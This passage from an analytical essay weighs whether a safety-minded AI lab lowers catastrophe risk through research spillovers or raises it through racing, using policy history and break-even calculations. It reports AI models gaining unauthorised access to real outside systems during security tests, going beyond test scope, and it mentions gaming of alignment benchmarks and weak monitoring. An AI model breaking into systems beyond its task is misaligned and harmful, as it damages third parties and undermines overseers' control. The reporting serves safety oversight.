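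OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment*, published the same month, describes training the company's reasoning models to recall the text of its safety policies and apply it before answering. The paper discusses Anthropic's method as earlier work and explains how its own differs. It is hard to say how much OpenAI drew on *Constitutional AI*, since Google DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained on a list of rules, three months before that paper appeared.

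Anthropic's influence on Meta is easier to trace because Meta used Anthropic's data. Anthropic had released a large set of human judgements about which of two answers was more helpful or less harmful. Meta's paper on Llama 2, a model it released in July 2023, lists about 44,000 of the comparisons on harm among the data for its safety reward model, which scores answers to steer training towards safe ones. Meta had also collected 1.4 million comparisons of its own. It kept the outside data because they did no damage and might help the reward model handle unfamiliar cases, which suggests that they helped only modestly.

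Auditing tools can affect rivals without their cooperation. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open tool in which one AI model poses as a user in invented situations and tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model under test, while another model scores the transcripts. Anthropic ran it on 14 models from several companies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was an early outside user and ran a version of it on Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5. A tool like this could make outsiders more likely to catch a careless developer, but that developer's models improve only if it fixes the problems they find.

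Anthropic and OpenAI had tried a more direct exchange that summer, when each tested the other's public models with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced false answers but made the models less useful. When the companies published the results in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its new GPT-5 did better on several of the problems. But the tests took place in June and July, and GPT-5 came out in early August, so most of its training must have happened before OpenAI had the results.

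Outside review of companies' risk assessments has also spread. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an independent review by the non-profit METR. By February 2026, Google, Meta and OpenAI had joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic's example may have helped recruit the other three, but the expertise that served all four companies was METR's.

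Labs also learn from one another's accidents. After an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into outside computer systems. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had missed these incidents until the OpenAI hack prompted the search. In this case, useful safety information passed from the supposedly less careful lab to the more careful one without a research paper.

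### Safety policies that tightened, then loosened

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most commonly cited evidence that rivals imitate a careful lab. Other labs published similar policies after it, but governments were also urging them to do so.

| Date | What a company published | What governments were doing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Britain was preparing the first AI safety summit and asking companies for their safety policies |
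| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The summit had taken place the month before |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Days later, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks |
| February 2025 | Meta's framework and a draft from xAI | The Seoul promise fell due at a summit in Paris that month |

Meta's long delay is easier to explain as a response to a deadline than as a response to Anthropic. OpenAI's framework is more likely to have imitated Anthropic's, because it came before the Seoul promise. But the idea was not purely Anthropic's, since METR (then called ARC Evals) had helped develop it. Anthropic showed that a company with commercial products could commit to it, which probably made it easier for governments to ask other companies to do the same.

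Legislation can bind rivals that would not copy another lab's safety practices voluntarily. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin in which Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in passing the law and argued for a stronger version, at a time when AI regulation was politically risky for the company. Amodei is judging his own company's importance, but if he is even partly right, lobbying may have changed rivals' conduct more reliably than example did, at least in what they publish.

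Companies also wrote policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability level without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Google DeepMind's February 2025 update made its adoption of the safeguards depend partly on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but promised to announce the change and to stay more protective than that rival.

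Anthropic went furthest in 2026, when it dropped the promise to pause from version 3 of its policy. It argued that the least careful developers would otherwise set the pace. In Mowshowitz's account, Calvin objects that Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not show that risk was low enough. Calvin also objects that Anthropic was the first company to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has nothing binding on the models it uses internally. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

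The clearest written case of a lab loosening a safety promise because of competition comes from Anthropic, the lab that was meant to lead the race to the top. It shows that rivals put pressure on Anthropic, but doesn't establish that Anthropic put any pressure on them. However, if companies copy one another's policies, they can copy the exceptions too. OpenAI's clause came six months after Anthropic's footnote, about twice the gap between their original policies.

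Anthropic has continued to revise the details. Its *Risk Report* (2026), which describes the position in mid-July, lists new wording for the thresholds on automated AI research and on biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz thinks the biological threshold has become narrower, because it now depends only on whether a model can replace scarce human experts. He expects companies to act sensibly when a model is plainly dangerous, and to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Each rewrite may be reasonable, but a rival or regulator can't rely on a commitment that the company may change in this way.

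### The White House accord

The broadest common standard so far came from politicians. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 asks each of its six signatories to set up four layers of control, which Gan describes in detail:

- internal monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- an internal team that checks that the monitoring works;
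- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The one-page text leaves open whether any of it should later become law. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

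The accord extends to Meta and xAI, at least on paper, the kind of outside evaluation that Anthropic had already invited. Anthropic's example probably had little to do with this. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to a series of alarming safety failures, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Regular meetings between the companies could help spread safety knowledge by giving engineers a place to compare methods. But the companies don't have to publish what their auditors find, so the most useful information may never leave the company that paid for it. Meetings between competitors may also raise antitrust concerns, which could make lawyers cautious about what the companies share.

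Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because audits do not change the racing hurdle and labs would offset part of any safety gain by speeding up. Writing the four layers into law would make them compulsory, but each lab would still choose its own speed.

The argument is about incentives and assumes that audits affect only the amount or quality of safety research. An auditor could also slow a lab down by persuading its board to delay a dangerous AI model, which Gan's model cannot represent. The accord is barely two months old, so it is not yet known whether boards will act on such advice.

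### How safe is the cautious lab?

Apart from any effect on other labs, Anthropic's entry helps only if its systems are safer than those of the lab that would otherwise have taken its place. Anthropic's rating of the risk that misaligned models would contribute to a catastrophe has risen slightly, from "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025 (Bowman and colleagues) to low in its August 2026 report. According to Mowshowitz, the report's arguments would support "very low", and Anthropic chose the higher category to allow for greater uncertainty.

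Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that conclusion for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and its success in training models to behave well. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

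A rival with equally capable models and little interest in safety would also be low-risk by this reasoning, so the review attributes little of the low risk to Anthropic's caution. The reasoning will also become less reassuring as models improve. The review was light, relying entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although Jurkovic and colleagues say it removed nothing and changed none of their conclusions.

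METR had much better access, including to non-public data, for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for automated AI research. If so, Anthropic either missed the signal or interpreted it differently.

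Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents that came to light this summer, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some test runs, which contained the fourth case, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

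The configuration mistake can't explain what happened in Britain, where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models were off in every run, so the figure is better evidence of the model's inclinations than of the danger to customers.

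Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had been slower to concede this to Congress. In a letter it later withdrew, it said the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration.

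None of this shows how Anthropic compares with its rivals. On the same day as the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic also publishes more about its failures than it has to, which makes it look worse than a company that says nothing. A fair comparison would need the same tests on every lab, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that the model was trained to pass it.

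### Has Anthropic made the others hurry?

The best evidence that safety research has passed between labs dates from 2022, before Anthropic had released anything. Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that it trained the first version of Claude that spring and kept it for safety research. *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, The Atlantic, 2023) reports that rumours then spread within OpenAI that Anthropic was building a chatbot. In November, according to three people who worked there, OpenAI's leaders told employees that they had to launch one within weeks, which led to ChatGPT.

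If this account is right, Anthropic sped up a rival while holding back its own product. OpenAI heard that a competitor had a chatbot but couldn't know that the competitor meant to wait, which is the problem of hidden restraint in the models of pacing. The effect was probably short-lived, because OpenAI already had the technology, was preparing GPT-4, and might well have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway. The article also relies on current and former employees' memories of a decision that must have had several motives.

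By late 2026 Anthropic was a major competitor for the same chips, customers and researchers as other labs, regardless of what it published. Mowshowitz thinks its unreleased system, called Model 2 in the August report, was probably the best in the world. In September, reports of its planned public share offering suggested a valuation above $2 trillion, compared with roughly $1.4 trillion for OpenAI in a private funding round.

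Calvin also lists $500 billion in deals for computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and heavy spending on speeding up AI research, with Claude taking the lead in 26 percent of AI development tasks. Amodei answers that these are ordinary business and came before his call for a slowdown. Both can be right, because in the models competitive pressure comes from ordinary business at the frontier, and Anthropic's strategy requires a great deal of that business. After the accord, the company said that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei now says the company could have handled that remark better.

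However, Anthropic kept its Mythos-class models from general release for months, and it doesn't sell to companies based in China. The labs would also have had reasons to race without Anthropic, because Google, Meta and xAI were competing too. When Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in December 2025, the main threat was Google's Gemini 3, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than two weeks later.

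Release dates alone can't show how much it added. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, the same day Anthropic opened Claude to customers, and neither launch could have been a response to the other. Such coincidences are common when several companies release models often. If four rivals each release a notable model every 60 days on average, at random, the chance that at least one does so in the two weeks after any given Anthropic release is 1 − exp(−4 × 14/60), or about 61 percent, even if no company reacts to the others. The Atlantic's report is stronger evidence because it includes a motive.

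The same caution applies when labs slow down around the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training this summer, as Cotra notes, but this may not be a case of a rival following a careful lab's example, as a supporter of the race to the top might think. OpenAI announced its slowdown on August 18, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), nearly two weeks before Anthropic described its own changes and before Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Both companies had just discovered that their models had been breaking into other people's computers, and either might have slowed down regardless of what the other did.

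## When do the spillovers outweigh the added racing pressure?

Case histories can show that a rival picked up a piece of safety research, but not whether the research made up for having one more company in the race. That comparison needs a common unit, such as cumulative hazard. Gan's tables contain enough numbers to work out how much a new lab's research would have to achieve to offset the added racing pressure. The break-even figures below are new calculations from those tables and their underlying equations. Gan does not report these figures, which describe the same illustrative scenario as the tables.

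### The break-even condition

Let H₁ be the cumulative hazard without the newcomer, and H₂ the hazard once it has joined but shared nothing. In Gan's model safety knowledge multiplies the hazard, so it is easiest to measure its effect as a fall in log hazard, the natural logarithm of H. If the newcomer's research lowers log hazard by G, the hazard ends up at H₂ × exp(−G). Entry lowers risk when this is below H₁, which means

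G > ln(H₂/H₁)

The right-hand side, R for short, is the rise in log hazard that the newcomer causes. The left-hand side is what remains of its research after several deductions:

G = A × u × (1 − d) × (1 − c) − L

- **A** is the fall in log hazard if every lab used all of the published findings and nobody changed speed.
- **u** is the share of the findings that labs actually put to use. It depends on whether rivals have researchers who can apply them.
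- **d** is the share that would have existed anyway, either because rivals would have done the work themselves or because the newcomer's staff would have done it elsewhere. In the earlier example of crowding out, 1.0 of the 2.1 published units replaced rivals' work, so d was 48 percent.
- **c** is the share lost to risk compensation. Gan's figures for better safety research imply a quarter to a third.
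- **L** is the rise in log hazard from capability leakage, about 0.058 for each month that the findings take off the takeoff period in a three-lab race.

The newcomer's own conduct is part of R, since H₂ includes the danger from its systems and the effect of its pace on rivals.

Because the deductions multiply, they can remove most of the benefit. Suppose a research programme could lower log hazard by 1, which would cut the hazard by 63 percent. If labs use half of the research, 48 percent of what they use would have existed anyway, and speeding up cancels a third of the remaining benefit, then G is 1 × 0.5 × 0.52 × 0.67, or 0.17. The hazard falls by only 16 percent, even with no leakage.

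### A third lab that races like the others

In Gan's race, a third lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent. The cumulative hazard rises from 0.755 to 1.386, so R is 0.61. To bring the risk back to 53 percent, the third lab's research has to cut the hazard by 46 percent, net of any speeding up by rivals.

In Gan's results, the risk with three labs racing is 59 percent when the safety yield is 1.5 times its baseline and 44 percent when it is twice the baseline. By interpolation, the yield would have to be about 1.7 times its baseline to bring the risk down to 53 percent. Throughout the takeoff period, every lab would then have to learn in a month what would otherwise take more than seven weeks. Under Gan's rule of a 25 percent safety share, knowledge grows 1.62 times as fast and the racing risk is 53.6 percent, which supports this estimate.

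The requirement is different for findings that every lab already has when the takeoff begins. They lower the hazard by the same proportion at any pace, and the value of a month of delay by that proportion too. By Gan's equations, a cut of about 11 percent is enough to send three labs to maximum speed. Beyond that point, further findings reduce the hazard without making the labs speed up. To break even, the findings have to cut the hazard at a given pace by 55 percent, which is equivalent to what the labs would normally learn in a little over nine months.

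Rivals also have to use the research. With three labs at the same pace, the newcomer's own systems account for a third of the hazard, so making them perfectly safe would cut the hazard by 33 percent, short of the 46 percent needed. At least in this model, a third lab therefore cannot justify its entry by being careful with its own systems unless its research also spills over to rivals or it slows down.

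### A third lab that holds back

A restrained newcomer adds less racing pressure, so its research has less to offset. The table uses Gan's results for one restrained lab, and the last column gives the safety yield needed to return the risk to its level before the newcomer joined.

| Newcomer | Chance of catastrophe, before and after | Rise in log hazard, R | Net cut in hazard needed | Safety yield needed |
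|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third lab, racing at 50% research | 53% → 75% | 0.61 | 46% | About 1.7 times |
| Third lab, held to 5% research | 53% → 65% | 0.33 | 28% | About 1.3 times |
| Third lab, held to 0.06% research | 53% → 57% | 0.11 | 11% | About 1.1 times |
| Fourth lab, racing | 75% → 81% | 0.19 | 18% | About 1.2 times |

The yields for the two restrained labs come from solving Gan's equations approximately, holding the newcomer's research share fixed and letting its rivals respond. Gan's table rounds risks to whole percentages. This matters most for the smallest entrant, whose required cut could be anywhere from about 8 to 13 percent because of the rounding alone.

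Holding back to 5 percent nearly halves R. But the newcomer still cannot break even by making its own systems safer, because at that pace they account for only about a sixth of the hazard. Neither can a lab at 0.06 percent, whose systems add almost no hazard. Most of the hazard it has to offset comes from its rivals, which race harder when there are three labs than when there are two, even if the third is barely advancing.

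### Why a fourth lab can be easier to justify

A fourth racing lab raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent, and its research has to cut the hazard by only 18 percent to offset this increase. One reason is that four labs already race at the model's limit of 95 percent research, so they cannot speed up further.

The same limit prevents risk compensation from offsetting the newcomer's research, as at Modeling Cooperation's performance boundary, so c is zero and the full gain remains. An 18 percent higher safety yield is then enough to bring the risk back to 75 percent.

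A fourth lab might offset the hazard its entry adds even without publishing anything. Its own systems account for 25 percent of the total hazard, and it has to remove only 18 percent. If its systems were about 70 percent safer than its rivals' at the same pace, the total would return to its level with three labs.

The cut in hazard that a new lab's research must deliver to offset the added racing is largest for the second lab and falls with each one after it. In Gan's model, a single lab has nobody to race and bears all of the hazard it creates, so it would choose the slow pace that competing labs would reach only under a common rule, and the risk would be 6 percent. A second lab raises the risk to 53 percent, and its research would have to cut the hazard by 92 percent to offset that increase.

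The first rival also adds the most harm in a very different model. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi 2026), firms choose when to release a product that becomes better and safer with time, and whoever releases first gets a larger share of the market. Suppose that share is 60 percent, the discount rate is 10 percent a year, and the product's remaining shortfall in quality shrinks at a rate of 100 percent a year. A firm without a rival would wait 2.4 years. With one rival, the first release comes after about 0.7 years, when the product does 29 times as much harm. Safety research would have to remove 97 percent of that harm to cancel the effect of competition. Firms in this model ignore the harm when they choose a date, so such research would not lead them to release even earlier.

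The requirement for a fourth lab is therefore low because the first three have already done most of the damage, leaving its research less to offset. A fourth lab that breaks even still leaves the world at a 75 percent risk.

The result also depends on letting labs put up to 95 percent of their computing power into research. No real company would reach that limit, because it would have nothing left to serve customers. If labs had to keep a fifth of their computing power for customers, their research could not go above 75 percent. A fourth lab would then raise the risk to 79 percent, and its safety research would need to cut the hazard by 12 percent to offset the increase. A tighter limit makes the added risk easier to offset because the other three labs have less room to speed up.

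### Changing the assumptions

The table below shows how far the published findings would have to cut the hazard if every lab used them in full and nobody sped up. These cuts are larger than the net cuts given above because they are measured before any deductions. The calculation assumes that labs below their maximum speed cancel a third of any gain by speeding up, and that labs already at the limit cancel none.

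| Assumption changed | Third lab, racing | Fourth lab, racing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 18% |
| Contest half as sensitive | 54% | 34% |
| Contest twice as sensitive | 0% | 0% |
| Hazard fixed per lab | 55% | 30% |
| Findings also bring the end of the takeoff two months closer | 66% | 26% |
| Labs use only half of the findings | 84% | 32% |
| Half of the research would have happened anyway | 84% | 32% |
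| Both of the last two | 97% | 54% |

Halving the contest sensitivity makes every lab slower and safer, but adding a third lab still raises the risk from 33 to 49 percent, so its research has to offset nearly as large a proportional increase as at the original sensitivity. A fourth lab becomes harder to justify because the others are no longer at maximum speed and can accelerate in response. Doubling the sensitivity pushes labs to maximum speed even when there are only two, so a third or fourth lab can't make the race any faster. Any useful finding from an added lab then lowers the risk, although the risk starts at 81 percent.

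If each lab brings its own hazard, the net cut required from a third lab's research drops slightly, and the cut required from a fourth's rises. A fifth lab, which adds no risk when labs share a fixed total hazard, now raises the risk from 83 to 87 percent, and its research must achieve a net cut of 13 percent. The newcomer's caution also matters more under this assumption. A fourth lab makes the other three slow down slightly, so if it kept pace with them and its systems were at least 84 percent safer than theirs, it would lower total risk without publishing anything. A third lab at 0.06 percent research would need a net cut of only about 4 percent from its findings.

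The overall level of danger hardly changes how good the third lab's research has to be. When Gan fits the model to a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a third lab raises the risk from about 15 to 25 percent, and the net cut it needs is about 44 percent instead of 46. Someone who thinks Gan's 75 percent is far too high can therefore still use the proportions.

How many of the findings other labs use, and how many would have existed anyway, matter much more. If labs use only half of the findings, and only half of those are ones no one else would have produced, a racing third lab would need research that could remove 97 percent of the hazard under ideal conditions. For a third lab held to 5 percent, the figure is 86 percent, up from 39 percent without those deductions. No one has measured either share for frontier labs. Both could easily be one half or lower, because there are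 few documented cases of one lab's safety research changing another's product.

There is a reason to expect adoption to be incomplete even when rivals are willing. General safety work may not fit a particular company's systems as well as work done for them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, builds this into a model in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The supplier can train the model on safety data, which helps every firm, and each firm can add data of its own. If a firm adds k examples and the supplier n, the firm's effective total is

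k + (n + 1)^ρ

With ρ at 0.5, 10,000 of the supplier's examples are worth about 100 of the firm's own. A firm that still does its own safety training will also do less of it when the supplier does more, because the two amounts are added together. Tsoy finds that the supplier may invest too little, since the firms don't pay it for the full benefit. A lab that publishes for free gets even less back from its rivals.

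Tsoy's model covers everyday failures, such as toxic or unqualified answers, where more data steadily reduces mistakes. Knowledge about how a model might escape control could transfer between companies better than knowledge about these failures if the danger comes from something all the systems share, or much worse if it depends on details of how one company trains.

### A slower lab may learn less

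In Gan's model, a lab that slows down does no less safety research, because every lab puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety and learns at the same constant rate, however capable its models are. This assumption conflicts with Anthropic's main argument for being at the frontier, which is that some safety research needs the most capable models. If Anthropic is right, a cautious lab that slows down adds less racing pressure but may also have less safety research to publish.

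Under Gan's arrival formulas, if one lab holds its research to 5 percent, its rivals reach the end of the takeoff period after about 19 months. By then the restrained lab has covered only 16 percent of the capability scale, and it needs 33 months to finish. A lab at 10 percent research would have covered 24 percent, and one at 0.06 percent would have covered 2 percent. At full speed, three quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of the scale, so the restrained lab would have to prepare its rivals for dangers in systems far more capable than its own.

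The values of R determine how much output a lab can lose before holding back stops being worthwhile. Racing adds 0.61 to the log hazard and a 5 percent research share adds 0.33, so holding back is worthwhile if it lowers G by less than 0.28. A lab whose research would just break even while racing could therefore lose up to 46 percent of the research's net effect, while a lab twice as productive could lose only 23 percent. Cutting the research share to 0.06 percent puts R 0.50 below its racing value, and the more productive lab could then lose up to 41 percent.

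The better a lab's safety research, the stronger its case for staying near the frontier, provided the research depends on being there. This conclusion is uncomfortably convenient for any ambitious lab. The case is also easy to exaggerate, because only research that others use and would not otherwise have had counts. A lab that measures its output by papers published could decide to race because of findings that hardly change the hazard.

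Cutting capability research from 50 to 5 percent also has an opposite effect, because it frees 45 percent of a lab's computing power. If the lab moved all of that into safety, it would learn 2.1 times as fast by Gan's formula. The speedup is smaller than the tenfold increase in safety computing power because half of the baseline learning in the model needs no dedicated computing power and the other half has diminishing returns. It is still well above the 1.3 times that a lab at 5 percent research needs. If the other labs got even 30 percent of the newcomer's increase in learning speed, the newcomer would roughly break even, before any deduction for research that would have happened anyway.

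Smaller shifts also help. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan notes that OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligence, over four years. A lab with a 20 percent share would learn 1.5 times as fast as one with a 5 percent share. Gan also finds that early safety research is worth more because the knowledge protects every later model. This favours a lab that does a lot of safety research before the most dangerous systems exist, and such a lab has less need to be at the frontier.

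The answer may depend on funding, because investors may not accept a restrained lab's lower chance of winning the prize. The lab could sell access to its existing models, but customers would increasingly prefer its rivals' better ones. A lab that devotes half of its computing power to safety looks more like a publicly funded institute than a company about to list its shares.

Deep access to rivals' most capable models would ease the tension between safety spillovers and racing pressure, but if universities and non-profits could get it too, there would be less reason to start a frontier lab.

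### Has anyone modelled all of this together?

No published model seems to include an extra lab, differences in caution between labs, and safety knowledge that passes between rivals, though several include two of the three.

| Model | Extra lab | More cautious player | Safety knowledge others can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | Yes | Yes, a lab that goes slower | No, every lab learns at the same fixed rate |
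| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Yes | Yes, through commitment or a public project | No, safety comes from each firm's own resources |
| Qi | Yes | Yes, through voluntary commitments | No |
| Jensen and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | No | No | Safety advances at a fixed outside rate |
| Choi and colleagues | Firms choose when to launch | No | Yes, by watching a rival's launch |
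| Tsoy | No | No | Yes, from a supplier to its customers |

On competition, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closest to answering this question, because their model covers both the number of firms and a cautious public entrant. Adding a pool of shared safety knowledge to that model would answer the question most directly. On learning, Choi and colleagues come closest, because a firm in their model may hold back to see what happens to its rival's product. But the firm learns only whether that product is safe, and only after the rival has taken the risk. In *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, a leader shares discoveries with a laggard, but the discoveries are new technology and the number of players is fixed at two. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* leaves races with more than two players to future research and says that companion work covers safety research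 that the players pay for.

Combining separate models creates problems, the most obvious being that the deductions in the break-even condition may not be independent. Suppose one rival uses 80 percent of the published findings and another uses 20 percent. The simple average is 50 percent, but if the second rival causes twice as much danger as the first, the average weighted by danger is 40 percent. Careless labs are probably both more dangerous and worse at using safety research, so a simple average makes the newcomer look better than it should.

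Some effects may also be counted twice. A company that closes a safety team and gives its chips to capability researchers is an example of both crowding out and risk compensation, and the models that supply d and c were not built to separate the two. In Gan's model, labs cannot cut their safety research. If they could, a published finding might lead them to drop some of it, and the target yield of 1.7 times would be too low for a third lab.

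The condition also treats the newcomer's behaviour as fixed. A lab would choose its pace, its safety spending and what to publish together, and its rivals would respond to the combination. An incumbent that expects a safety-minded newcomer to publish might cut its own research in advance. It might also slow down if it expected the newcomer to show soon which precautions work. Jensen and colleagues found that helping a slightly more cautious developer can raise risk because of how its rival reacts, and a condition built from separate parts would miss such an effect.

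The calculations also apply the higher safety yield to every lab from the first day of the takeoff period, but research takes time to write up, check and adopt. Near the end of a full-speed takeoff, a finding that reaches a rival's engineers three months late could miss the period when most of the danger arises, yet it would still count in full towards A.
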